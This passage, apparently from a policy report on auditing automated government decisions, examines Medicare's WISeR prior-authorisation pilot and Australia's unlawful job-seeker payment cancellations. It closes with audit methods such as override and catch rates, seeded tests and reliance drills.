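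The 13 or 14 treatments (counts differ) include steroid injections for pain, implanted nerve stimulators, skin substitutes for wounds and keyhole surgery for arthritic knees. CMS left out emergency care and care that would put patients at substantial risk if delayed. In April it also postponed review of two treatments, one of them deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, according to Georgetown CHIR's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*.

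### From the request to the appeal

Under CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), a doctor sends the company a request with the patient's records, and the company uses software and clinical staff to compare the records with Medicare's coverage criteria. The company should normally answer within three days, or two if waiting could endanger the patient. A clinician must review the request and confirm that it does not meet the criteria before the company can refuse it. The doctor can resubmit a refused request any number of times and ask to discuss it with a clinician who knows the condition.

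She can also treat the patient without asking the company first. In that case the company reviews her claim before Medicare pays it, and she has 45 days to send the records.

A formal appeal is harder to reach because, after a refusal, the doctor must first provide the treatment anyway, submit a claim and wait for Medicare to deny it. If the appeal fails, the doctor or the patient may have to bear the cost. A patient who decides not to risk the cost goes without the treatment, so nobody checks on appeal whether the company was right.

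### Who controls each part

| Part of the process | Who controls it |
|---|---|
| Coverage criteria | Congress, CMS and, for some treatments, Medicare's regional claims contractors |
| Software | The company |
| Review records | The company, which also sends the regional contractor a log of each pre-payment review |
| Clinician who confirms a refusal | The company, as employer |
| Formal decision on the claim | The regional contractor, which has to follow the company's decision |
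| Appeal | Medicare's ordinary appeals system, which starts with the regional contractor and can lead to a judge |
| Ending the arrangement | CMS for a single company, CMS or Congress for the whole programme |

The regional contractors are private insurers that process Medicare claims. GAO, Congress's audit agency, concluded in its legal decision *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) that WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority" from these contractors to the six companies. A contractor that issues a denial under WISeR has no more power over the decision than an Australian delegate who issues a home-care funding level.

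WISeR does not change the written coverage criteria, as CMS stresses, but someone still has to turn them into software. Suppose a rule covers an injection only if the patient has already tried other treatment. The company's software may have to determine whether a doctor's note that says "exercises at home" is enough. If it treats such notes as insufficient, it can flag every similar request in the state.

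CMS must approve the template for the letters that tell doctors about a decision, and any change the company makes to it. The guide has no similar rule for software changes, but the companies' individual agreements with CMS, which take precedence over the guide, may have one. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, obtained those agreements by suing CMS and has published them.

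The guide also does not require the review log to record what the software recommended before the clinician decided. Without that record, CMS could check whether a refusal was justified but not whether the clinician had reached it independently. CMS could not calculate an override rate or a catch rate either.

### How the companies earn their money

The regional contractors receive the cost of their reviews whatever they decide. The six companies receive a payment for a refusal and nothing for an approval. CMS calculates the payment as

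B × (1 − d) × 25% × q

where B is the average amount Medicare pays when it covers the treatment in that area, leaving out the patient's own share. The discount d is the proportion of such claims that contractors in the state refused as medically unnecessary in 2025, because CMS does not want to pay for savings it was already making. The last term, q, is a quality multiplier of 90%, 95% or 100%. EFF earlier gave the companies' share as up to 20%, perhaps because CMS changed the payment terms in December 2025.

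Suppose the average payment for a procedure is US$5,000 and the discount is 10%. Both figures are invented, but the rest of the table follows CMS's rules.

| What happens | Company receives |
|---|---|
| It approves the request | US$0 |
| It refuses, with a top quality score | US$1,125 |
| It refuses, with the lowest quality score | US$1,012.50 |
| It refuses, then approves a resubmission within 120 days | US$0 |
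| It refuses, and the doctor wins an appeal | US$0, or it repays what it received |

The American Medical Association, which represents doctors, objected before the launch that paying companies by the volume of refusals creates a clear risk that they will refuse necessary care. CMS answers in its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* that the rules reward accuracy. A company gets only one payment per patient for each treatment, however many times the doctor applies, and covers the cost of every review itself, so a wrong refusal costs it money if the doctor applies again.

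The argument works only if the doctor resubmits the request. Suppose the company wrongly refuses the procedure in the table, and a second review would cost it US$100. If the doctor resubmits and gets approval, the company is US$100 worse off than if it had approved the first request. If she gives up, it is US$1,125 better off. On these figures, the company profits from wrong refusals on average if more than about 8% of doctors give up.

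This doesn't show that any company sets out to make money by refusing requests. The incentive could have an effect without anyone intending it. A company would lose income by fixing software that wrongly flags too many requests, but gain income by fixing software that approves too many. Managers with a limited budget might well fix the second fault first.

### Quality scores, audits and penalties

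CMS scores each company on measures such as accuracy and speed. A company that scores 85% or more receives full payment, one that scores from 60% to 84% receives 95% of it, and one that scores lower receives 90%. The penalty is small enough that a company paid at the lowest rate could recover the lost income by refusing about 11% more requests.

CMS also has stronger sanctions. It can demand a corrective action plan, withhold payments or remove a company from the programme, and it says it will regularly audit decisions against the coverage criteria. Removal would cost a company far more than 10% of its income, so the threat could work if the company expects CMS to find its mistakes. Whether the company expects this depends on how many refusals CMS audits, who chooses them and whether the auditors see the full medical record. A log that contains only the company's own reasons would make a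 wrong refusal look more justified than it was.

From July 2026, a company must exempt doctors from review if they made at least 10 requests in an assessment period and had at least 90% of them approved. Companies may lower the 90% threshold but not raise it. The exemption spares these doctors some paperwork and costs the companies little, since they earn almost nothing from doctors whose requests they nearly always approve.

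Payment by results isn't entirely new in Medicare. GAO points out that some auditors already earn a share of the overpayments they recover. But those auditors review claims Medicare has already paid, after the patient has been treated, while a wrong decision by a WISeR company can stop a patient from getting the treatment at all.

### The first months

According to EFF's records, Innovaccer told CMS about a month before WISeR's launch that its software was unfinished and only partly tested. CMS would not postpone the launch, so the company said it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready.

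Hanson's Newsweek article *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* describes letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies between January and March. Genzeon had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days. Zyter had sent no decision letters. CMS told Virtix that it had received complaints about blank or incomplete letters and questioned its pattern of refusals. Innovaccer's online portal was still not working on 5 February, a month after it should have opened, and CMS threatened to withhold payment.

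Genzeon took "full responsibility" and said it had resolved most of the causes. Zyter said it had joined about a month after the others and that its problems were technical and had not affected clinical reviews. The published records contain no written replies from Virtix or Innovaccer. Hanson reports that CMS demanded a corrective action plan from Innovaccer, while EFF says Virtix had to submit one, so CMS may have asked both.

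*New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026), written for EFF, reports that the programme has caused widespread delays and refusals. Two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*, from the critical newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, draws on a Washington Post investigation and reports an estimate that 62% of requests in Texas were approved at the first attempt.

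These rates do not show how many refusals were wrong. Companies can refuse a request because of a technical error or a missing document, so Medicare would cover some of the refused treatments once the doctor sent the right papers. Local coverage rules and doctors' habits could also explain part of the gap between Washington and Texas. CMS could find out how much the companies contribute to the gap by sending all six the same requests and comparing their decisions.

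Delays are better documented. One request went unanswered for 83 days, according to EFF. In an April survey by the Washington State Hospital Association, 16 hospitals said approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures they had previously completed in about two. Doctors in Ohio described patients in severe pain waiting for spinal procedures. People with bad experiences are more likely to fill in a feedback form, so these accounts cannot show how common such cases were.

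Ohio also shows why an auditor should not judge a company by its refusals alone, because a company can refuse nothing while its patients wait for surgery. Even if Innovaccer approved everything at first, a doctor still needed a tracking number from the regional contractor's system to bill for the treatment, and one doctor reported waiting more than six weeks for it.

There seem to be no published figures on how many WISeR refusals doctors have successfully appealed. A low number would not show that the refusals were correct, because a patient has to get the treatment before anyone can appeal.

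### The case for the programme

Traditional Medicare pays doctors for each service, so they can earn more by providing treatments that patients do not need. Unneeded treatments cost money and can cause infections and other complications. CMS's request for applications cites an estimate that waste accounts for 25% of all US health spending. WISeR covers only treatments that already have public coverage criteria. CMS hopes that early reviews will save doctors from learning after the treatment that Medicare won't pay.

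Health economists writing in The Independent think WISeR could save money but want CMS to watch closely for harm to patients. HEALTH CARE un-covered cites a KFF analysis that traced much of the potential saving to the inflated price of one treatment. If that is right, CMS could achieve much of that saving by paying less for the treatment, without making anyone wait for approval.

The programme has reduced the use of the treatments it covers. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) summarises a study by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett, who compared the six states with the rest of the country before and after the launch. From January to June 2026, epidural steroid injections in the six states fell by 15.0% relative to the other states, and the other covered treatments fell by 19.5%. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service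 use amid public backlash* reports that services outside the programme showed no significant change, which makes a general fall in demand an unlikely explanation.

Neprash said the study could not yet show whether the missing care was "wasteful or necessary". The study also combines refusals, delays and requests that doctors never made because of the paperwork. Separate figures for Ohio would help distinguish these. If injections also fell there while Innovaccer was approving every request, refusals could not have caused the drop.

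### The dispute in Congress

In May, GAO issued a decision in response to four senators who had asked whether CMS should have submitted WISeR to Congress before the programme started. The Department of Health and Human Services, which includes CMS, had told GAO that its notice announcing the programme was only guidance, that participation was voluntary and that the coverage rules had not changed. GAO disagreed, noting that although the companies had volunteered, doctors in the six states could choose only between a review before treatment and a review afterwards. It also said that new reviewers with new software and different incentives could produce different decisions under the same rules. GAO did not find that they had done so, and it acknowledged that requiring clinicians to confirm refusals was a safeguard.

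Democrats then introduced resolutions to repeal the programme. In July the Senate voted 46–50 along party lines against considering one of them, according to Hanson. Some Republicans also had doubts. In June the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee had approved a bill that would have barred federal spending on WISeR. The bill stalled, and a temporary spending law left the programme running. That law expires on 11 December 2026, so the next spending bill could still end WISeR, regardless of the companies' agreements with CMS.

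### What the companies disclose

CMS chose the six companies from 66 applicants. The applications are now public and should show what each company claimed about its product. EFF also asked for any tests of accuracy, bias or invented information, but says little is known about how the software works or what data the companies used to train it.

An agency that buys software often has to start with the supplier's account, because the supplier knows the product best and may treat the details as a trade secret. That account can be true but omit information the agency needs. Cohere, for example, says its technology is "never used to deny care but rather to automate approvals". If so, it works much like Canada's visa software, and a clinician decides every request the software does not approve. CMS would still need to know how often the software fails to approve a valid request, and whether clinicians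 treat the lack of automatic approval as a reason to refuse, which Canada trains its visa officers not to do.

CMS could test this by changing only the software's mark on a request, as an auditor could do with the Austrian scores. Innovaccer's warning shows that suppliers sometimes disclose problems voluntarily. CMS received the warning about a month before the launch and went ahead anyway, so better disclosure would not have been enough.

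### Suppliers behind the supplier

It is unclear whether any WISeR company relies on another firm's general-purpose language model. Many public services could eventually rely on one, as the British asylum tools already do with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The agency would then depend on a supplier that may have no contract with it and may never have considered how the agency would use the model.

An update to the underlying model can change decisions even if the agency and its contractor change nothing. Suppose a contractor's software wrongly flags 50 of 1,000 old requests in a test. After an update, it wrongly flags 40 of the same requests, but 25 of these are ones it used to get right. The error rate falls from 5% to 4%, but 25 patients would be worse off. Clinicians who had learned to look for the old mistakes may also miss the new ones. An agency that checked only the overall rate would not see these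 new errors, so it should compare the two versions case by case.

The contractor may be able to avoid unexpected changes in the model by staying on a fixed version. When the supplier withdraws that version, the contractor has to move to another model by the supplier's deadline, rewrite its instructions and repeat its tests. It may also be unable to rerun an old case for an appeal, which is a good reason to save the original output and a record of the version that produced it. An agency can avoid the deadline by running a model on its own computers, but it then needs staff to maintain the model.

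Innovaccer approved every request while its software was unfinished, which left Medicare to pay for any unnecessary treatment. If it had held the requests until the software worked, patients would have had to wait for treatment. An agency should decide what happens to cases if the replacement isn't ready in time before it signs the contract, because a supplier that earns money only from refusals may not choose to approve them all.

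## Who can stop the process: cancelled job-seeker payments in Australia

CMS launched its Medicare programme about a month after a contractor warned that its software was not ready. In Australia, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) received a warning in September 2023 about software that was already cancelling unemployed people's benefits. It did not stop the cancellations until July 2024, almost ten months later.

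A public official had looked at every one of these cases. The law gave these officials a choice that the software left out, whereas the rules forbid Australia's home-care delegates to change a funding level.

### From a missed appointment to a cancelled payment

People on JobSeeker Payment and some similar benefits usually have to apply for jobs, attend appointments and agree to a plan for finding work. Since July 2018, the Targeted Compliance Framework has determined what happens if they don't. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) describes a largely automated system with three stages, called the Green, Warning and Penalty Zones.

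For most people, an employment provider contracted by the government sets the tasks. If someone misses one without a valid reason, the provider can record a demerit, which moves the person from the Green Zone to the Warning Zone. After three demerits, the provider interviews them to check whether the tasks are suitable. After five, Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, makes its own assessment. Anyone it considers capable of the tasks enters the Penalty Zone.

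If that person then misses a task, the software suspends their payment, and a Services Australia official investigates whether they had a reasonable excuse. If they didn't, they lose one week's payment the first time and two weeks' payment the second. The third time, the software cancels the payment, and the person has to wait four weeks and apply again. Four weeks of JobSeeker Payment came to at least A$1,430 in 2025.

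Providers do not make the final decision, but their records influence it. Investigators for the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) observed Services Australia interviews and found that the background information from providers looked minimal and generic. Between July and September 2024, 61% of findings that someone was not capable of their tasks were due to newly disclosed information. Someone who struggled to explain her circumstances to a stranger could therefore reach the Penalty Zone by mistake.

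### A choice in the law but not in the software

Until 8 April 2022, the law said that Services Australia "must" reduce or cancel the payment of someone who persistently missed tasks without a reasonable excuse. An amendment then changed "must" to "may". After the change, an official who rejected an excuse also had to consider whether a penalty was the right response. The government's explanatory notes gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but turns up later the same day.

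The software and the procedure stayed the same. The official still considered only the excuse, and once she recorded a failure, the system cancelled the payment automatically.

| Official's view of the case | What the law allowed | What the system did |
|---|---|---|
| The person had a reasonable excuse | Payment continues | Payment continued |
| No excuse, and cancellation is appropriate | Cancellation | Cancelled the payment |
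| No excuse, but cancellation is too harsh | Payment continues | Cancelled the payment |

The official had decision power, because accepting the excuse would have prevented the cancellation. An auditor who checked only whether a human could change the outcome might have approved the system. But an official who thought cancellation was too harsh could prevent it only by recording an excuse she did not believe. A home-care assessor might similarly change an answer to get a higher level. An auditor should list every outcome the law permits and check that the official can reach each one honestly.

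The Commonwealth Ombudsman counted 985 unlawful cancellations, affecting 964 people, between 8 April 2022 and 4 July 2024. First Nations people made up 46% of those affected but, on average, 16% of people using the employment service. About a quarter of those affected had a recorded vulnerability, such as mental illness or homelessness.

DEWR later reviewed the cancellations and offered compensation only where it thought an official using the discretion properly would not have cancelled the payment. By 1 December 2025, it had recommended compensation in 651 cases, or about two-thirds. The reviewers worked from old and sometimes sparse records, so this figure is rough, but it suggests that proper use of the discretion would have changed the outcome more often than not.

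### Why nobody changed the software

DEWR told the Commonwealth Ombudsman that it had not planned any changes to the process because the amendment was supposed to reflect existing practice. Its policy staff, who instructed the lawyers, assumed the lawyers knew how the automation worked, while the lawyers assumed the policy staff understood the new wording. The lawyers later said the amendments were "never designed to support automation of decisions". Together the two groups knew enough to spot the problem, but neither checked what the other knew.

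Services Australia nearly spotted the problem in April 2021, while DEWR was preparing the bill. It asked for more detail about the removal of "must" and described a meeting on its questions as "critically important". After the meeting, DEWR wrote that the bill would support existing processes and not change them. Services Australia raised no further concerns, and it could not show the Ombudsman any record of how it had assessed the effect on automatic cancellations. The government introduced the bill a month later.

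The quality checks relied on the same assumption. DEWR tested whether the software followed its business rules, so software that correctly applied an outdated rule would pass. Services Australia checked whether decisions had a legal basis, but its staff believed that automatic cancellation had one. A tester who started from the amended law could have found the fault with one made-up case of a person who had no excuse but should have kept the payment.

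DEWR also had earlier reasons to distrust the system. In April 2020 its IT staff found an error that kept people in the Penalty Zone for too long, and in June 2021 they found another with the same effect. DEWR did not release fixes until August and September 2023, by which time the two errors had affected 1,165 people. The fixes then caused a new fault, which wrongly imposed 99 penalties on 73 people.

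### From the warning to the pause

The fault was discovered by chance at a meeting with the Australian Government Solicitor, the government's legal service, about a related matter. A chronology in DEWR's *Commonwealth Ombudsman Investigation into the Targeted Compliance Framework Draft report 1* (2025) shows what happened next.

| Date | Who knew | What held back a stop |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April 2022 | Apparently nobody | Both agencies thought the process was lawful |
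| 11 September 2023 | DEWR staff, and Services Australia within days | They wanted legal advice, but did not formally request it until 20 October |
| 15 February 2024 | DEWR staff had heard an outline of the likely advice | The written draft was not ready |
| 25 March 2024 | DEWR had the written draft, and sent it to Services Australia the next day | The agencies and the lawyers were still establishing how the system worked |
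| 1 July 2024 | DEWR's Secretary had heard the lawyers' likely conclusions | She paused cancellations three days later |

The Secretary, the department's most senior official, could probably have ordered a pause at any time after April 2022, because the amended law no longer required anyone to cancel a payment. It is less clear whether Services Australia could have stopped the cancellations on its own, since it made these decisions under powers delegated by DEWR. No official handling individual cases could have stopped them for everyone.

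A meeting with the Secretary first appears in the chronology in June 2024, when the lawyers proposed postponing it. She may have known about the problem earlier, but for much of the period the chronology shows only staff and lawyers exchanging questions and drafts. An agency could avoid this by requiring staff to tell someone with the power to stop a process as soon as they have serious doubts about its legality.

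The Commonwealth Ombudsman thought it was unclear whether DEWR should have paused in September 2023, but said that DEWR knew enough to pause once it had the March draft. He concluded that DEWR had passed the risk to job seekers by continuing. The Secretary replied that she did not have advice based on all the relevant facts until July. She blamed part of the delay on the system's "convoluted design", which made it hard to trace who or what decided each step.

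The record partly supports her. The lawyers said in May that the March draft needed reconsidering, and they withdrew it on 3 July. But the views she relied on when she ordered the pause were also preliminary, and the final advice did not arrive until 23 September. DEWR could have paused on the same basis in March and resumed if the lawyers changed their minds.

If cancellations occurred at a steady rate, about 360 came after the September warning, including about 120 after the March draft. The compensation DEWR recommended averaged about A$1,440. Pausing cancellations in September 2023 would therefore have cost the government about A$500,000 in benefits, even if the lawyers had eventually found every cancellation lawful. DEWR has since recommended repaying much of that money.

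### One case, one function or the whole system

| What stops | Who can stop it | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| One person's penalty | A provider or a Services Australia official, for example by accepting an excuse | The same process for everyone else |
| One function, such as cancellations for persistent failures | The DEWR Secretary | Demerits, suspensions and other penalties |
| The whole framework | The government, with Parliament if the law has to change | Benefit payments, if the agency can still make them |

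The Secretary paused cancellations in stages, starting in July 2024 with those for persistent failures. In September she paused cancellations for people who had not got back in touch with employment services within four weeks of being told to. In March 2025 she also paused cancellations for people who had lost a job through their own behaviour, as well as the one- and two-week penalties.

Providers and software could still suspend payments throughout. The Australian Council of Social Service (ACOSS) said in August 2025 that hundreds of thousands of people were having their payments suspended each quarter. Shepparton News describes the whole system as "paused since 2025", but these suspensions continued during that time.

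Even the functions DEWR had paused did not stop completely. Between October and December 2024, the system cancelled the payments of 45 people who had not reconnected, although the Secretary had paused those cancellations on 24 September. At the end of 2025, DEWR was still manually pausing cancellations for persistent failures. An auditor should therefore test a pause by putting a made-up case through the process and then check the live records for penalties dated after the pause began.

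Letters and guidance also have to change. On 7 February 2025, Services Australia was still warning at least one person that another missed task could lead to cancellation. DEWR did not announce the July pause when it began. It briefed the Ombudsman in November 2024, and its Secretary made her first full public statement in February 2025. Until people knew about the fault, they had little reason to look for the records they would need to claim compensation.

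### The cost of stopping

When DEWR paused cancellations, people who would have lost their benefits kept them. If it had shut down the payment system to look for the fault, everyone on benefits could have gone without money. A plan for stopping the process therefore needs a safe default, meaning what happens to each case while the process is off. The agency should choose that default based on which mistakes it can correct later. Continuing payments might cost the government four extra weeks of benefit, which it can absorb, while wrongly stopping them can lead to an eviction that back pay two years later does not undo.

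Penalty Zone suspensions have the opposite default, because the software withholds the payment before an official has considered the person's excuse. If DEWR paused only the investigations, people could stay suspended with nobody to restore their payments. DEWR would also have to stop new suspensions and release the payments already on hold. The Commonwealth Ombudsman recommended reviewing automatic suspension, ideally to give people five days to reconnect or explain themselves before losing any money.

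The framework is supposed to make people look for work and attend appointments, and some may do less of both during a long pause in penalties if they know that their payment is safe. DEWR could estimate the effect by comparing attendance before and after the pause became public. The risk of lower attendance is a reason to repair the system quickly, but it does little to justify continuing to cancel payments unlawfully in the meantime.

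### The return of penalties

DEWR accepted all seven recommendations in the Ombudsman's first report and hired Deloitte, a consulting firm, to examine the software. In June 2025 Deloitte said it could not give assurance that the system worked reliably or produced results consistent with the law. The Ombudsman's second report, in December, criticised DEWR's compensation process for making people search for old information to fix an error the agencies had made. DEWR accepted the recommendations that applied to it and in October 2026 began inviting people to claim.

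According to DEWR, two functions resumed on 26 October 2026: cancellations for people who do not reconnect within four weeks, and suspensions for people who refuse suitable work. The cancellations that the Ombudsman found unlawful have not resumed. DEWR's current Secretary, Simon Duggan, said in August in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* that he expected them to resume in the first quarter of 2027.

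The Ombudsman acknowledged concerns about cancellations under the reconnection rules, which have since resumed, but his investigation focused on the other 985. The reconnection cancellations are much more numerous. In *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations that were unlawfully operated*, a joint statement with four other groups, the Antipoverty Centre (2026) says that Services Australia cancelled more than 80,000 payments under these rules in one year before the pause. One of the groups, Economic Justice Australia, estimates that about 310,000 people have had payments cancelled illegally.

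Duggan had made the restart conditional on successful testing and better guidance for decision-makers. The groups say DEWR has not shown that its new processes solve the legal problems. They also point out that a safeguard Parliament required in 2022, the Digital Protections Framework, is still not in place. The framework is meant to cover matters such as bias, privacy and natural justice, and DEWR consulted the public on a draft in September 2026.

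Cancellations are due to resume in 2027, and DEWR promises in *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* that human decision-makers will consider each person's circumstances, including the risk of homelessness. A human was also involved in the earlier cancellations, so DEWR should test whether an official who rejects a person's excuse can still decide against a penalty and keep the payment going.

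## How to carry out the audit

DEWR could test its repaired software with a single made-up case. Most audit questions take more work because different people hold the evidence. The supplier may have the version history and the IT team may have the logs, while only the official knows why she agreed with a recommendation. An auditor who asks for "everything about the algorithm" will probably get a technical description of the model and little about how people use it.

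It is better to start from a decision, such as refusing a benefit, than from a piece of software. The auditor can take 20 recent cases with different outcomes, follow each one from the application to the final letter, and list every rule, database, screen and person that affected it.

An auditor can draw the result as a map, as in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, a study of the Dutch benefits tool Avola. The researchers mapped the process with arrows pointing down for instructions and up for feedback, then asked municipal staff, ombudsman staff and civil society groups to correct the map. One weakness they identified was that the city might answer complaints one at a time without ever adding them up, so nobody would ask the supplier to fix a recurring error. An auditor should look for places where upward feedback is missing in this way.

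### Evidence and tests for the six questions

| Question | Documents to request | Log fields to examine | Person to interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the criteria? | Every version of the rules, weights and cut-offs, with the approval for each change | Version used in each case | Whoever last changed a rule |
| What enters the evidence base? | List of data sources, sharing agreements, known gaps and exclusions | Source and date of each record, failed matches | The manager who handles data corrections |
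| What does the official see? | Screen designs, summary prompts, training slides | Documents opened, in what order and for how long | An official, while she works on a case |
| Can the official reject the recommendation? | Override rules, software permissions, productivity targets | Recommendation, decision and reason, with the time of each | One official who often overrides and one who never does |
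| Who controls the model? | Contract, payment terms, update notices, test results | Model and prompt version, original output | The supplier's engineer and the agency's contract manager |
| Who can stop the process? | Written powers to pause, fallback plan, incident reports | Start and end of each pause, decisions made in between | The manager on duty and the most senior person in the plan |

The documents describe how the process should work, so the auditor also needs to test each step.

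To audit the criteria, the auditor can run 200 old cases through the current and previous versions of the rules. If 30 recommendations change, whoever approved the new version had power over those 30 cases before any official opened a file. The auditor can then ask officials to decide the 30 cases under each version to see how many outcomes also change.

The auditor tests the evidence base by adding a record that the agency already holds but does not use, and counting how many results change. HMRC could have tested its payroll check this way before moving it to the end of the process.

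**What the official sees.** The auditor prepares two versions of a file, one with a decisive fact in the summary and the other with it only on page 34 of the transcript, and gives each version to one of two similar groups of officials. If the groups reach different decisions, the person who designed the summary has power over the outcome. Screen recordings can help explain the difference, but the auditor should get the officials' consent and hide applicants' names.

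**Rejecting the recommendation.** The auditor should ask an official to try entering every outcome the law allows. If one is missing, as it was in DEWR's system, whoever designed the menu has ruled it out. The software may also discourage disagreement by requiring a long explanation and alerting the official's manager. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends requiring a written reason for agreeing as well as for disagreeing, so that agreement isn't the easier option. Busy staff might paste in the same reason each time, but an auditor could detect that.

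To find out who controls the model, the auditor asks the agency to reproduce a result from last year and to explain the model's most recent update. If the agency needs the supplier's help for both, the supplier controls the model in practice, even if the contract gives control to the agency.

To rehearse stopping the system, the auditor tells the manager on duty about an invented fault, then times the team as it goes through the real steps on a copy of the system. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) has a template that helps with the preparation. In its example, people handling individual cases are allowed to ignore the software's evaluation, and those who oversee the whole system are allowed to switch it off. The rehearsal shows whether each of them knows this. The manager might also find that only the supplier can switch the software off and that the supplier doesn't answer the phone at weekends,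 which would leave the agency unable to stop it then.

### What the log should record

Many of these tests depend on a log that nobody can alter without detection. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes one for agencies that use language models to help assess grant applications. The model runs in a protected part of the processor, which produces a signed and timestamped record. The record links the applicant's original file, the cleaned-up text the model read, the versions of the model and scoring guide, and the output. An auditor could then tell if the agency had used the wrong version of either or later altered a score, without seeing how the model works.

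Bicakci points out that such a record does not prove an evaluation fair or correct. It also covers only the software's part of the decision, so the log has to record the official's part too: when the recommendation appeared, what she opened before and after it, and what she decided.

### Override rate and catch rate

Neither the override rate (the share of recommendations officials reject) nor the catch rate (the share of wrong recommendations they correct) shows how often officials change a right recommendation. Suppose two offices each use the same software on 10,000 cases, and it is wrong in 800 of them. Each case has only two possible outcomes, and the auditor knows which is right.

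| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 300 | 300 |
| Wrong recommendations corrected | 120 | 270 |
| Right recommendations changed | 180 | 30 |
| Wrong recommendations left in place | 680 | 530 |
| Total errors after review | 860 | 560 |
| Override rate | 3% | 3% |
| Catch rate | 15% | 34% |

Office B's officials remove 240 errors overall. Office A's officials add 60, so that office would make fewer mistakes if its officials accepted every recommendation. That alone doesn't justify removing the officials, because some errors do more harm than others. If the 120 corrections kept people from losing their homes and the 180 mistakes each gave someone an extra week's benefit, applicants are probably better off with the officials. The auditor should report the two kinds of error separately.

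In a real office, nobody knows in advance which 800 recommendations are wrong. An auditor who reviewed only the overrides would find most of Office A's mistaken overrides but would miss the 680 errors that its officials approved. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* therefore recommends also checking a sample of cases where officials agreed with the recommendation.

The auditor could tell the two offices' catch rates apart by reviewing 800 files in each office, made up of all 300 overrides and a random 500 of the 9,700 agreements. About 35 of the 500 sampled agreements would be wrong in Office A and about 27 in Office B. Allowing for sampling error, the auditor could put Office A's catch rate at roughly 12% to 21% and Office B's at 27% to 44%.

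If there are more than two outcomes, an override can replace one wrong answer with another. For example, an assessor might move someone who needs level 5 from level 3 to level 4. The auditor should count this in the catch rate as an error the assessor noticed but did not fully correct, and report how far the new result was from the right one.

### When nobody knows the right answer

Auditors can't check many public decisions against a known right answer. If the Home Office refuses an asylum claim and the applicant later disappears, it may never learn whether the refusal was right. The law may also let an official choose between several reasonable outcomes, in which case overriding the software isn't necessarily a correction or a mistake.

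One substitute is a panel of experienced officials who independently decide a sample of cases without seeing the recommendation or the original decision. If they agree, the auditor can use their answer as a provisional standard. If they split 3–2, the auditor should record the case as disputed instead of counting the minority view as an error. Some members should come from outside the office being audited, because officials who work there may share its habits.

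Appeals are a poor substitute because only some people appeal. But an auditor can still check the facts on which a decision rests, and so can measure catch rates for factual errors even without catch rates for outcomes. For example, an auditor may be unable to find out whether an asylum seeker would be safe at home, but can check whether the summary mentions the policeman's warning.

### The effect of the recommendation

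Auditors can measure the effect of a recommendation by comparing officials' decisions on similar cases that received different recommendations. This doesn't require knowing the right decision, so it also works when the right decision is disputed.

Comparing raw figures would exaggerate the software's influence on decisions, because the people it recommends refusing often have weaker cases anyway. An auditor has three main ways to compare people with similar cases.

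**Random display.** The software calculates a recommendation for every case, but officials see it only in cases chosen at random. Suppose the software recommends refusal in 1,000 cases and officials see the recommendation in half of them. If they refuse 400 of the 500 cases where they see it and 300 of the 500 where they don't, displaying the recommendation raised refusals from 60% to 80%. Switching the recommendation from "refuse" to "approve" could have a larger effect than hiding it. To measure that effect, the auditor needs test files with opposite recommendations.

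Hiding the algorithm's advice in live cases is easiest to defend when nobody knows whether the advice helps. If good evidence shows that the advice prevents serious harm, an agency shouldn't withhold it at random. When an official's decision differs from the hidden recommendation, a second person could review the case before the decision takes effect. Showing officials a deliberately false recommendation in a live case is much harder to justify, and it is unnecessary because the agency can use test files instead.

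The auditor can compare cases just above and just below a threshold. Suppose the software recommends refusal for scores below 40. Someone who scores 39 is probably very like someone who scores 40, but the official sees a different recommendation. If officials refuse 60% of people just below the line and 35% of people just above it, the recommendation may account for most of the 25-point gap. The auditor should also plot the refusal rate across the other scores, because some of the gap may be part of a gradual trend.

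This method uses decisions that officials have already made, so it puts no applicant at further risk. The auditor still needs access to personal records and a legal basis for using them. The result applies only to people near the threshold, and it will be misleading if staff change answers to move people across it. It may also be misleading if something else changes at the threshold. In Allegheny County, a mandatory flag changed the label on the screen and also required supervisors to document a reason for dismissing the report, so a jump at the threshold would combine both effects.

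In a seeded test, the auditor puts cases with known errors into the process, without letting the resulting decisions take effect, to see who notices the errors and how often. If other officials get the same files with the correct recommendation, the auditor can also measure how the recommendation affects decisions.

Software can have considerable power over a decision even when its recommendation has only a small effect in an experiment. It may have selected which files reached the official or written the summary she relied on, and an experiment that changed only the final recommendation would not measure either influence.

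### Running a seeded test

In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) propose reliance drills, which are similar to the seeded test. An organisation deliberately makes an AI system's advice worse and checks whether staff follow it. Hunter and colleagues compare the drills to the fake scam emails that companies send their employees.

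Under their definition of over-reliance, a person relies too much on the software only if she follows its advice on a problem she would have solved better alone. The auditor therefore needs a third group of officials who get the same file with no recommendation. If these officials make the same mistake, the file may be difficult, and removing the recommendation would not help.

The planted error has to be plausible. Hunter and colleagues suggest varying its size if nobody knows in advance how serious a mistake must be to matter. An auditor could change an income figure by A$20 in one file and A$2,000 in another, then see how large the error has to be before officials notice it.

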